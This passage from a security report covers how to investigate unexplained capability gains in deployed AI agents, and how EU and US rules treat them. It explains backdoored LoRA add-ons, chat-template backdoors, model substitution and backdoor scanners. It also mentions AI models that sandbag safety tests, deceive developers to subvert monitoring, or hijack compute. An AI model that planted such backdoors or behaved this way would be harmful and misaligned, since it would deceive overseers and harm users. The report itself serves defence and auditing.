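An attacker who needs people to choose to install a poisoned component has a reason to raise its scores. LoRA add-ons suit this attack because they are small and easy to share. One for a 14-gigabyte model may take up only 10 megabytes, and public sites host hundreds of thousands of LoRA add-ons.

In *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) built coding and maths add-ons for the older model Llama 2 and planted two kinds of backdoor in them. One made the model negative about a particular politician, and the other made it mention Amazon when somebody asked about OpenAI.

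| Version | Coding benchmark | Maths benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 alone | 17.4% | 27.7% |
| With a clean add-on | 19.8% | 30.2% |
| With the politician backdoor | 22.0% | 29.3% |
| With the Amazon backdoor | 19.4% | 29.9% |

All four poisoned add-ons raised Llama 2's score, by 1.6 to 4.6 points. But the clean add-ons raised it by about 2.5 points, so most of the gain presumably came from the coding and maths training. The best poisoned coding add-on beat the clean one by 2.2 points. If the team used the benchmark's standard set of 500 test problems, the difference is 11 problems, which could easily be chance.

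A gain of this kind may show that somebody has installed an add-on, but it is almost no evidence of whether the add-on is safe. Clean and poisoned add-ons produce similar gains, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The company may also have recorded the installation as a routine upgrade, so this is another case where an explained gain still needs a security check.

Poisoning can also leave an add-on's accuracy unchanged. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained add-ons that classify messages as harmless or as attempts to hijack an AI system. With no poisoned examples, the add-on was 95.7% accurate, and adding the trigger phrase to a hostile message got it past the classifier 1.7% of the time. With 25 poisoned examples, accuracy was still 95.7%, but the trigger worked every time. Lelle then trained 30 more add-ons, each with between 15 and 24 poisoned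 examples. As the number of poisoned examples increased, the trigger's average success rate rose from 31% to 94%, while average accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 96.8% with no clear trend.

An attacker could instead make a poisoned model attractive by planting test answers in its training data, which can raise its benchmark scores. In 2023 Shuo Yang and colleagues trained a 13-billion-weight model on reworded test questions, and it matched the much stronger GPT-4 on those benchmarks. But there seem to be no published before-and-after scores for a backdoored model promoted this way, so the evidence for this attack is weak. A model whose scores jump on public benchmarks but not on a private panel deserves suspicion, though the cause may only be careless data collection.

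### A different model under the same name

Model substitution means secretly serving a different model from the one the customer is paying for. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) gives the example of a researcher who relies on a model's advertised abilities and unknowingly gets answers from a weaker one. Providers usually substitute models to save money, so the customer usually sees a loss of capability. A provider may also use the cheaper model for only some requests, or send recognisable benchmark questions to the advertised model.

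Even so, substitution could produce a gain when it ends. Suppose the advertised model passes 62% of a company's panel and a cheaper one passes 42%. If the provider sends 30% of requests to the cheaper model, the company will measure a baseline of 56%. When the provider stops, the score will rise by

share of requests substituted × difference in pass rates = 0.30 × 20 = 6 points

The company would see an unexplained gain, but the problem would have occurred in the months before it. At 10% substitution, the gain would be only two points, too small for one run of a 400-task panel to detect reliably.

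A provider might also serve a stronger model than the one it advertises, perhaps to impress investors or reviewers. Some users suspected this with Reflection 70B, a retrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Matt Shumer, chief executive of the startup HyperWrite, released it in September 2024 and called it the best open model in the world. Its announced score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, was 99.2%. One researcher questioned the score because more than 1% of the benchmark's official answers are probably wrong, so even a perfect model should score lower.

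The testing firm Artificial Analysis then found that the public weights did worse than the ordinary Llama 3.1 70B on a test of general knowledge. Shumer blamed a faulty upload and gave some testers access to a privately hosted version. It did better, but the testers could not confirm which model was answering. Some users suspected the service was passing their requests to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive worked on Shumer's model, denied this. In a post-mortem that October, he reported a bug in the scoring code and a corrected GSM8K score of about 95%.

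The implausible score was a useful warning because it led outsiders to a real fault. But the confirmed fault was in the measurement, and the outside tests never settled whether another model had answered any requests. Many people were also eager to test this famous new release, whereas a company that sees its own agent gain six points will have to do the checking itself. Where the weights are public, it should test the published files and the hosted service separately.

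### Tampering with instructions

On May 14, 2025, users of the social network X noticed that the chatbot Grok was bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. Grok's developer, xAI, said the next day that somebody had made an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions early on May 14, California time. The change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and had bypassed the company's normal review. xAI said it would publish Grok's instructions, prevent employees from changing them without review and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

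Programming or maths tests would probably not have caught this. Users found it within hours because the edit was so clumsy that it affected conversations about other subjects. An edit that applied only to questions about one company's products might have lasted much longer. Comparing the live instructions with the last approved copy would have revealed either edit almost immediately.

Some edits to a system's instructions raise its scores, such as deleting a list of forbidden tasks or adding a password that unlocks a hidden ability. Rerunning the same tests with the approved instructions should expose these edits.

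The investigator also has to check the software that assembles the prompt. Downloadable models usually come with a chat template, a short piece of code that arranges the instructions and messages into the text the model reads. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes an attack that changes only this template, not the weights. Without the trigger, the model receives a prompt byte-for-byte identical to the one a clean template would produce, so its ordinary scores can differ only by chance. The altered package also passed the hosting platform's security scans.

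### Files, running models and access logs

Checking the files is the best place to start because it takes little effort and the result is usually clear. A cryptographic hash turns a file of any size into a short string, and changing a single character of the file produces a different string. On approval day, the company should record hashes for the weights, add-ons, chat template, instructions, tool settings and serving code. If a hash no longer matches, the file has changed since approval. The agent's memory changes constantly, so the company has to compare its entries with a dated copy instead.

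A digital signature also shows where a file came from. The publisher signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the publisher signed that exact file. Neither check shows that the file was clean to begin with. An attacker who publishes a poisoned add-on can sign it too, and if the company approved that add-on, its hash will still match the one on record.

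A correct file on disk does not prove that the server is running it. Some processors offer remote attestation, which works in three steps:

1. As the machine starts, the processor computes hashes of the software it loads.
2. It signs those hashes with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
3. The customer checks the signature and compares the hashes with the approved ones.

This identifies a model only if the loaded software also hashes the weights and includes the hash in the signed statement. The provider has to offer the service, and the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

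Customers without attestation must rely on the model's behaviour. The output fingerprints in the monitoring plan can show that a model has changed since approval, but not that it was the advertised model when it was approved. *API-TAIL* (2026) measures how likely the claimed model would be to write the responses received. Ordinary differences in settings, such as temperature, shift this likelihood across the whole batch, whereas substituting another model for some requests affects only those responses. In tests on 26 honest endpoints serving two open models, the method's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When a cheaper model answered 10% of requests, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings.

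The test would be useful in an investigation but awkward for routine monitoring, because a company that ran it every week could get up to about four false alarms a year even if the provider were honest. It would also be hard to use on a closed model, because the customer needs to know how likely the genuine model is to write each response.

For agents, *AgentProv* (2026) checks whether a different model has been substituted by comparing the tools the model chooses in a set of test situations with those a trusted copy chooses. It detected the substitution in all 630 pairs of models tested. This method has an advantage over comparing text, since the team found that a test based on wording could wrongly flag an honest provider as serving the wrong model.

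If the files or the running model have changed, the access logs should show who changed them. The investigator compares the time of the gain with every login, edit, deployment and permission change around that date, and checks whether each was approved. xAI, for example, was able to say when somebody edited Grok's instructions. IAPS recommends logs that not even the company's own staff can alter, because an insider with access to the model may also have access to its logs.

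These controls may be weaker than customers assume. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which Forethought calls a rough research note, argues that replacing a deployed model with a secretly altered one could be much easier than poisoning its training data. The author suspects that frontier AI companies do not reliably prevent such swaps. This is a guess, but customers have little evidence to refute it.

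### Where the training data came from

Hashes and logs made after approval cannot reveal that a model was poisoned before it was approved. For that, the investigator needs data provenance, a record of what went into training, where each part came from and who added it. A developer can then trace a suspicious document to its source and look for others from the same place. Forethought wants companies to keep tamper-proof records of all training data, so that an attacker cannot add unrecorded examples.

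Inspectors can't realistically find poisoned documents by reading a random sample when the documents are as rare as in the 250-document study. In the largest models' training data, about one token in 620,000 came from a poisoned document. If all the documents were of similar length, an inspector would have to read about 1.9 million documents for a 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned one. Automated filters can check the whole dataset, but they only work if they can recognise the poison.

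Provenance matters most for attacks without a fixed trigger phrase. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, defines a model with a secret loyalty as one that covertly advances the interests of a particular person or organisation. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that audits without access to a model's weights mostly failed to detect such loyalties. Automated checks of the training data did better, although they became less precise as the share of poisoned examples fell.

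A company that downloads or rents a model usually has no access to the model's training data. But it can keep provenance records for its own additions, such as add-ons, reference documents and any examples used for further training.

### Microsoft's backdoor scanner

Backdoor scanning comes last because it takes the most work and gives the least certain answer. In February 2026, Bullwinkel's team at Microsoft published a scanner that looks for a trigger without knowing what it is. The scanner relies on a surprising weakness of backdoored models, which tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. It has four steps:

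1. It gives the model nothing except the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 different sampling settings. The model often reproduces training examples, and in a backdoored model these may include the trigger.
2. It searches the output for fragments that keep recurring, using a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
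3. It tests each fragment as a possible trigger and keeps the ten most suspicious.
4. It adds each of the ten to ordinary requests and checks whether the model's answers change drastically.

The third step combines three signs of a trigger into one number, where a lower number is more suspicious:

loss = γ × attention + δ × randomness + ζ × likelihood of the normal answer

Attention is how much the model draws on the fragment while it processes the rest of the prompt. A trigger tends to get little attention, as if the model were handling it separately. Randomness usually falls, because a triggered model has fewer things it might write. The answer it would normally give also becomes unlikely. The Greek letters are weights that set how much each sign counts. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that part of a trigger is often enough to set off a backdoor, so the scanner does not have to recover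 the exact text.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat one hostile phrase, and 5 of 6 that made it write insecure code. It raised no false alarm on 13 clean models. When it missed a backdoor, it had either failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or not ranked the trigger among the top ten.

Those are good results for a difficult problem, but the sample was less varied than its size suggests. The 41 models all had the same hostile phrase as their target, and many differed only in training method or random seed. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13. The fourth step also depends on what the investigator decides to measure. The team used one score for fixed phrases and another for insecure code, and a different kind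 of backdoor might need a third.

Memorisation may be weaker in other models. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried the approach on their own backdoor, only 1 of 512 sampled outputs was related to it. Their activation-matching method, also used in the earlier search for hidden ability in a sandbagging model, does not depend on memorised text. Across eight backdoored models, prompts with the trigger scored between about 5 and 67 standard deviations above ordinary ones. Prompts that resembled the trigger but did not activate the backdoor scored only 0.7 to 15 above, so an investigator who never tries the right kind of prompt could still miss the backdoor. The team also chose a few groups of test prompts because they were close to a trigger.

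Lelle tested a simpler detector for add-ons. It puts various phrases in front of ordinary inputs and checks for unusual changes in the output. When some of the phrases resembled the trigger, it separated poisoned from clean add-ons perfectly. When none did, it caught 83 to 87% of the poisoned ones with no false alarms. A second detector, which examined only the add-on's weights, separated the two perfectly on a model with 1.5 billion weights, but its AUC fell to 0.65 on one with 7 billion.

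Microsoft recommends its scanner as part of a wider defence. The scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed response and may miss other kinds, including those with triggers that depend on context. It also needs the model's files, so a customer who rents a model has to ask the provider to run the scan. None of these methods uses benchmark scores, and a company can scan a downloaded model before deploying it, even if nothing odd has happened.

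### How often a gain would expose each attack

Nobody has published the share of real attacks that produced a capability gain, and the experiments are too small and artificial to estimate it from. The last column of this table is therefore a rough judgement. It assumes that the company runs a private panel large enough to detect a gain of about six points.

| Attack | Usual effect on ordinary scores | How often a gain would expose it |
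|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | A fall | Almost never |
| Backdoor from poisoned training data | Little or none | Almost never, except through side effects of retraining |
| Altered chat template | None without the trigger | Almost never |
| Poisoned add-on | Often a small rise, as with a clean one | Sometimes reveals the add-on, rarely the backdoor |
| Test answers in training data | A rise on public tests | Rarely on a private panel |
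| Cheaper model under the same name | A fall | Only when the substitution stops or shrinks |
| Stronger model under the same name | A rise | Often, if the difference is large |
| Edited instructions | Depends on the edit | Rarely, unless the edit removes limits or adds help |

Secretly swapping in a stronger model is the attack that a capability gain would expose most often, but it is probably also among the rarest, because the provider would normally pay more to run the stronger model. An intruder has a better reason to make the swap if the stronger model also carries a backdoor. The gain might then lead the investigator to the swap, but finding the backdoor would still require scanning the new model.

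## Deciding when a gain warrants an investigation

A full investigation of a gain is expensive. Running the current and approved versions ten times each on a 400-task panel would cost about $14,000 at the prices in the monitoring plan, not including the cost of checking access logs. A company therefore needs a rule for deciding which gains to investigate and how thoroughly.

### Why a gain deserves an alert

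The simplest argument for an automatic alert is that people are less likely to question a gain than a loss, so gains will probably go unchecked unless the company looks for them deliberately.

A gain can also mean that earlier safety tests no longer apply, even if the gain has an innocent cause. The company approved the system partly because tests suggested that it could not do certain dangerous things, and it may now be able to do them. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a framework for responding when a deployed model turns out to be dangerous, names two main sources of risk after release: improvements to deployed models and risks that the original tests missed.

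In one hypothetical example, a company raises the number of prompts users can send per hour. Agents that people had built on its model used to stall a few minutes into each hour, and now they work properly. Startups sell them widely, and somebody soon uses them to destabilise a small country's government. The company had not been attacked and knew exactly what it had changed, but it hadn't considered what the agents could do without the old limit.

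The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains a rule with a similar rationale. It exempts developers from some duties, such as publishing a summary of their safety report, if a model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, except for minor increases that don't materially add to the risk.

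The argument about safety tests is a reason to retest the system, not to search for an intruder. The case for retesting also depends on what improved, since a system that has become better at writing poetry probably doesn't need new hacking tests.

### Most gains are harmless

The most obvious objection is that ordinary gains are common and compromises are rare, so most investigations will find nothing. Stefan Axelsson made the classic version of this argument about computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). In his example, a network produces a million log records a day, about 20 of them from attacks. Suppose a detector catches all 20 and wrongly flags only one in every 100,000 harmless records. About 10 of its 30 daily alarms will still be false. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, there will be about 1,000 false alarms a day, and only 2%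 of alarms will be real. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate, not the share of attacks caught, is usually what limits a detector.

The same arithmetic applies to capability gains. In this invented example, 1,000 systems show a real gain, and a compromise caused 10 of the gains. Analysts compare each gain with the record of approved changes. This check clears 95% of the harmless gains and 5% of those caused by a compromise.

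| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
| Cleared by the check | 0.5 | 940.5 | 941 |
| Left to investigate | 9.5 | 49.5 | 59 |

About 16% of the remaining gains (9.5 of 59) are harmful. The check has removed 94% of the work, but five out of six investigations will still end with an innocent explanation.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what is at stake. An investigation is worth its cost if

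chance that the gain is harmful × loss prevented > cost of investigating

If an investigation costs $20,000 and always finds and stops a real compromise, the results for different starting rates are:

| Harmful gains per 1,000 | Left to investigate | Share of those that are harmful | Loss that would justify investigating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 1.9% | $1.1 million |
| 10 | 59 | 16% | $124,000 |
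| 50 | 95 | 50% | $40,000 |
| 100 | 140 | 68% | $29,000 |

Nobody has published the real starting rate, so a company can't know which row it is in. A bank whose coding agent can change its payment software might reasonably investigate even in the top row, while a company whose agent only drafts marketing copy might not investigate in any row.

The base-rate argument therefore counts against fully investigating every gain, but not against a quick first check. Better records could improve that check. If they let the company clear 99% of harmless gains instead of 95%, about half of the remaining gains would be harmful, up from 16%. If the company instead never cleared a harmful gain by mistake, the share would rise only to 17%.

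The check may wrongly clear more than the assumed 5% of harmful gains, because an attacker can supply a false explanation, as the XZ attacker did. If attackers fooled the check half the time, five of the ten compromises would pass as routine changes, and only 9% of the remaining gains would be harmful. A plausible entry in the change history should therefore not be enough to clear a large gain. Somebody should also confirm that a named person approved the change and that reversing it makes the gain disappear.

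### Attacks that never enter the calculation

Another objection is that careful attackers leave no gain to find. The poisoning experiments support this, since most backdoors barely changed ordinary scores. The example above hides the problem because it starts with systems that gained. Suppose those 1,000 systems were part of a larger group of 10,000, in which 100 systems were compromised:

| | Compromised | Not compromised |
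|---|---|---|
| All systems | 100 | 9,900 |
| Showed a gain | 10 | 990 |
| Showed a gain that the check could not explain | 9.5 | 49.5 |
| Showed no gain | 90 | 8,910 |

The check caught 95% of the compromises that produced a gain but only 9.5% of all compromises. Before anyone looked at the scores, each system had a 1% chance of being compromised. A system without an unexplained gain still had a 0.91% chance, so the absence of an alert was almost no evidence that a system was uncompromised.

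With these numbers, a gain on its own gives no information about compromise either, because 10% of compromised systems and 10% of the others had one, a likelihood ratio of 1. The ratio rises to 19 only once the company excludes gains explained by recorded changes, since 9.5% of compromised systems have an unexplained gain, compared with 0.5% of the rest. A company with poor records would therefore get little security benefit from watching for gains.

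This objection is correct, and it limits how a company should use the alert. The company has to check file hashes, review access logs and scan for backdoors on a schedule, whether or not a score has moved. If it can't fund both these checks and monitoring for gains, it should usually fund the checks first. But a few of the other problems in this report, such as a missing safeguard or an agent that has started cheating, are much more likely to raise scores, so the objection doesn't apply to them.

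### What an anomaly means

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why researchers had proposed so many machine-learning systems for detecting network anomalies while operators rarely used them. Part of their answer was that normal traffic varies so much that unusual but harmless events happen all the time. Mistakes also do more harm than they would in an online shop's book recommendations, because every false alarm takes up an analyst's time.

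They also described a "semantic gap" in which a detector reports that some activity is unusual, but the analyst still has to work out whether it is an attack. An alert that an agent's score has risen by six points has the same weakness.

A fixed task panel avoids some of these difficulties. Its tasks stay the same, whereas network traffic changes every day, so there is less normal variation to explain. Sommer and Paxson also recommended choosing a narrow target and understanding what the detector responds to. Following that advice, an operator might set an alert for when the agent begins to pass four tasks involving stolen passwords with no recorded change to its tools, rather than for any rise in any score. An analyst who receives that alert knows which transcripts to read and which permissions to check.

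The complaint about the shortage of good data is harder to answer. Nobody has a large collection of capability gains from real compromises to test alerts on. A company can partly make up for this with drills, such as secretly giving its agent a stronger model or an extra tool and seeing whether the team notices. A drill can measure how well the team finds that kind of change, but not how often real attackers make it.

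### Alerts and tired staff

Too many alerts can cause what O'Brien and colleagues call "alert fatigue", in which staff come to assume that each new alert is another false alarm. They cite research linking the large volume of security data to burnout and high staff turnover. Repeated testing alone can produce dozens of false alarms a year.

They recommend a scale of alerts from "gentle" to "code red", with a low threshold for mild responses and a high one for severe responses. They also separate false alarms from benign positives, where an alert correctly detects something real that somebody had approved, such as a planned security test. Many capability gains are benign positives. More test runs or a stricter threshold can reduce false alarms, but neither would stop an alert about a genuine improvement after an approved upgrade. To handle those alerts, the company should connect them to its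 change records, so that an expected gain is logged without paging anybody.

Silencing alerts for expected gains would help attackers, because an unauthorised change made on the day of a planned upgrade might go unnoticed. Engineers can guard against this by writing down how large a gain they expect before they install the upgrade. If they expect three points and the score rises by ten, the alert should still go off.

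### A graded response

The strength of the response should depend on the size of the gain, the kind of task that improved and how much of the gain remains unexplained. No published standard combines these three factors, so the following scale is a proposal.

| Response | When to use it | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Log | The gain is within noise, or an approved change explains it | Save the scores, settings and version numbers, and keep the old baseline |
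| Triage | The gain exceeds noise and has no recorded cause | Rerun the panel on another day, search the change records and read the newly passing runs |
| Investigate | The gain survives triage | Freeze a copy, replay the approved version, and check the files and access logs |
| Restrict | The unexplained gain is in a dangerous domain, or there are signs of unauthorised access | Limit what the system can do, or who can use it, during the investigation |
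| Withdraw | The company confirms serious tampering, or restrictions can't contain a dangerous ability | Take the system offline |

The size of a gain mainly affects how quickly a company should act. It might begin investigating a 12-point gain in bug fixing the same day but wait for more runs before acting on a three-point gain. It probably doesn't need to interrupt the service in either case. But a three-point gain that comes entirely from getting better at breaking into networks deserves restrictions sooner than the 12-point gain in bug fixing. If an approved change explains a gain in a dangerous domain, there may be no intruder to look for, but the company should still repeat its safety tests.

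Saving the records is useful even when a gain seems to warrant no further response. The European Commission's code notes that information about the events leading up to an incident is often scattered, and that some of it may be lost or overwritten before a developer learns of the incident. Records of a gain that looked trivial in March could help an investigator date an intrusion discovered in June.

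### Choosing a restriction

O'Brien and colleagues describe five kinds of restriction, which a company can combine:

1. Limit who can use the model, either by blocking certain users or by allowing only trusted ones.
2. Limit how often people can use it.
3. Remove features, for example by filtering its output or shortening the text it can take in.
4. Forbid certain uses or cut off its tools.
5. Shut it down.

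If the company's coding agent has unexpectedly improved at breaking into networks, it makes sense to cut off its network access and let only a few engineers use it. Limiting the number of requests would help less, because a single successful break-in could do serious damage.

Reverting to the approved version is often the easiest response, but that version may have the same problem. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that hijacks other users' requests to get more computing power. The developer shuts it down and refuses to replace it with an earlier model until tests show whether that model could do the same. A company that suspects poisoned training data should be equally careful, because the model may have been compromised before anyone approved it.

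Withdrawing a system can also harm the people who depend on it. Few other products relied on Microsoft's chatbot Tay or Meta's science model Galactica, because Microsoft shut Tay down after 16 hours and Meta withdrew Galactica after three days. The developer of a system that has been in use for a year should agree in advance with its most important customers on a fallback, such as an older model or a human operator. Its contracts should also allow it to impose restrictions.

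Commercial pressure makes such decisions harder. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a cautious company may lose money and customers to less cautious competitors. The pressure may be worse after a capability gain, because the company would be taking away a system its customers had just started to like better.

Someone needs the authority to act on an unexplained gain before senior managers have discussed it. O'Brien and colleagues compare this authority to the cord on Toyota's assembly line that lets any worker stop production. In their example of hijacked requests, the head of the security team shuts the model down in the early morning while the chief executive is asleep. The analyst on duty should at least be able to restrict the system.

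An immediate restriction isn't always the best choice, though. O'Brien and colleagues note that defenders sometimes avoid alerting an intruder until they know who it is and how to keep that person out. Waiting can be sensible if the company can watch the intruder safely, but it is hard to justify while an agent is attacking somebody else's computers.

The framework covers only models that the developer controls through an online interface. A developer that has released a model's weights can't restrict other people's copies, although each company that runs a copy can restrict its own.

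### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI adopted a time limit for dealing with serious alerts. Under the plan in its August 2026 technical report, its reasoning monitors page staff at any hour about the most severe problems. If the safety, security and research teams "cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive", OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also working on software to stop an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page.

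The rule changes what staff should do when they are unsure. Under it, the responders to June's port-sweep alert should have paused the test, because the alert was not a false alarm.

OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitor finding something concerning. If it met both targets, the activity could continue for about an hour before staff were notified. An alert that fast would still have been useful in July, when the agents first ran commands on a Hugging Face server more than 11 hours after they first obtained confidential data from one.

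The monitoring covers training, evaluations and OpenAI's internal coding agents. The report does not extend the pause rule to public products, where a pause would affect customers. OpenAI is also developing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate. The examples given include attempts to bypass security boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents, but not unexplained capability gains.

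The 30-minute rule should not apply to every unexplained gain, because confirming a gain takes at least one rerun on another day and staff could almost never clear one within 30 minutes. In the invented example, the company would pause 59 systems, about 50 of them for no good reason.

But a company could keep the principle and change the deadline. It might allow 30 minutes if there are signs of an intruder, one day for an unexplained gain in a dangerous domain, and two weeks for other unexplained gains. If the team has not found an explanation by the deadline, it would have to move up one level on the response scale unless a named manager gave written reasons not to. Otherwise, an alert could stay open indefinitely because nobody wanted to interrupt a system that was working well.

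### Reporting a gain in the EU

Whether a developer has to tell the authorities depends partly on where it operates. The EU's code is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act's rules for the most advanced general-purpose models. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the code's chairs write that they assumed those rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

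A developer that signs the code must send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why its model's risks are acceptable. Measure 7.6 requires the developer to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification "has been materially undermined". One example is that "the model's capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances have changed or will change materially". The European Commission lists further training, additional tools and more computation as possible causes, but the wording does not require the developer to know the cause.

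A material unexplained gain can require the developer to update its report. The developer must repeat the parts of its risk assessment that no longer hold and finish the update within a "reasonable amount of time". It then has five business days to give the AI Office access to the updated report. A material change in capabilities can also require the developer to review its whole safety framework.

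Reporting a serious incident is a separate duty with much shorter deadlines. Developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They have to report even if they only suspect "with reasonable likelihood" that their model caused the harm, but the harm must have happened. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of several listed outcomes, as quoted in the European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on other AI systems. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, the reporting form follows the code's list of required information. That list includes the resulting harm and who suffered it, which a developer with only an unexplained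 gain could not supply.

The investigation could still uncover something that must be reported. The code counts the theft of model weights as a serious breach, and its definition includes access by an unauthorised outsider. An intruder who accessed the weights would probably trigger the five-day deadline, but one who edited only the instructions might not.

### Reporting a gain in California and New York

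California's SB 53 requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations to report a "critical safety incident". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, gives four kinds:

- "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", if it "results in death or bodily injury".
- "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
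- "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".
- A model that deceives its developer in order to "subvert the controls or monitoring", outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

An unexplained gain is not on the list. Even proof that an intruder had altered the weights and caused the gain would not meet the first condition unless somebody was hurt. The legislature wrote that incident reports would help the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge in frontier artificial intelligence models", yet it oddly did not make the emergence of such a capability an incident.

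The fourth condition comes closest, because it doesn't require injury. Suppose a gain leads investigators to discover that a model deliberately failed a test for dangerous hacking skills. That could count as deceiving the developer to get around its monitoring, if the hidden skills were serious enough. But the gain would only be a clue, and AISI's auditing game suggests that the deception could be very hard to prove.

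California law gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also requires a public report before or at the time of releasing a "substantially modified" model. Large developers must explain how they decide what counts as substantial, and they could choose to include a large gain in capability. But the duty to publish applies to a version the developer deploys, and a developer that doesn't know its model has changed can hardly publish a report beforehand.

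New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The governor signed its final amendments on March 27, 2026 (BillSponsor, *New York Senate Bill 8828*, 2026). The bill defines a critical safety incident in the same four ways as California but gives developers 72 hours to report one (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) says that California requires a report only when an incident has definitely taken place.

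New York therefore requires reports at a lower level of certainty, but for the same kinds of events. A six-point gain by itself does not support a reasonable belief that a person has been injured. If other evidence supports that belief, a large developer should not wait for the investigation to finish before reporting. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists failure to report an incident among the violations, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

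These duties fall on developers of advanced models, so the company renting the coding agent would not normally have them. It can still report what it finds. The EU's code requires developers to tell customers about any direct channels for reporting serious incidents, and both states must set up a way for the public to report critical safety incidents.

### Counting a weakened safety case as an incident

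Under a different definition of an incident, some gains would be reportable before they did any harm. Ortega (2025), in *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats*, suggests requiring developers to write a "national security case" before releasing an advanced AI system. This is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that the system does not pose a national security risk. An incident would then be "any event which weakens a claim made in a 'national security case'", and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it.

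For example, a developer might claim that its system can't help someone without security training find and exploit software flaws, and support this with low scores on hacking tests. A sudden rise in those scores would weaken the claim even if nobody had misused the system and nobody knew the cause, though a rise in translation scores probably wouldn't. If the developer also claimed that the deployed model was the one it had tested, any unexplained change might weaken that claim.

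Ortega defends the approach by comparing it with other dangerous industries. In 2024, an American nuclear plant had to report that a backup containment building had not worked for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown. Genetic engineering laboratories must report when an organism escapes containment, even if nobody gets sick. If a developer told the government that its system lacked a dangerous ability and the system turns out to have it, that seems at least as important to report.

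The same unexplained gain in hacking ability would have different consequences under each set of rules:

| Rule | Is the gain reportable before any harm? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU code, Model Report | Yes, if the change is material | A reasonable time to update, then five business days |
| EU code, serious incident | No | 2 to 15 days once there is harm |
| California's SB 53 | Not by itself | 15 days after discovering an incident |
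| New York's RAISE Act | Not by itself | 72 hours after a reasonable belief |
| Ortega's proposal | Yes, if it weakens a claim | 24 hours after discovery |

Ortega's definition suits capability gains better than a test based on harm, because it covers gains that undermine a developer's earlier safety argument and excludes most others. Ortega acknowledges that it would give developers a reason to make as few claims as possible, since each claim adds something they might have to report. Ortega suggests that the government could review each developer's safety argument and require certain broad claims, such as that the system does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk.

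Ortega also leaves open how much evidence is needed to show that an event has weakened a claim. Read literally, the definition might cover a single lucky test run, and an agency that received every such result would soon have alert fatigue of its own. A workable standard might require that the gain reappear in a rerun on another day and affect tasks the developer cited as evidence of safety. The 24 hours would start once both conditions were met, even if nobody had found the cause.
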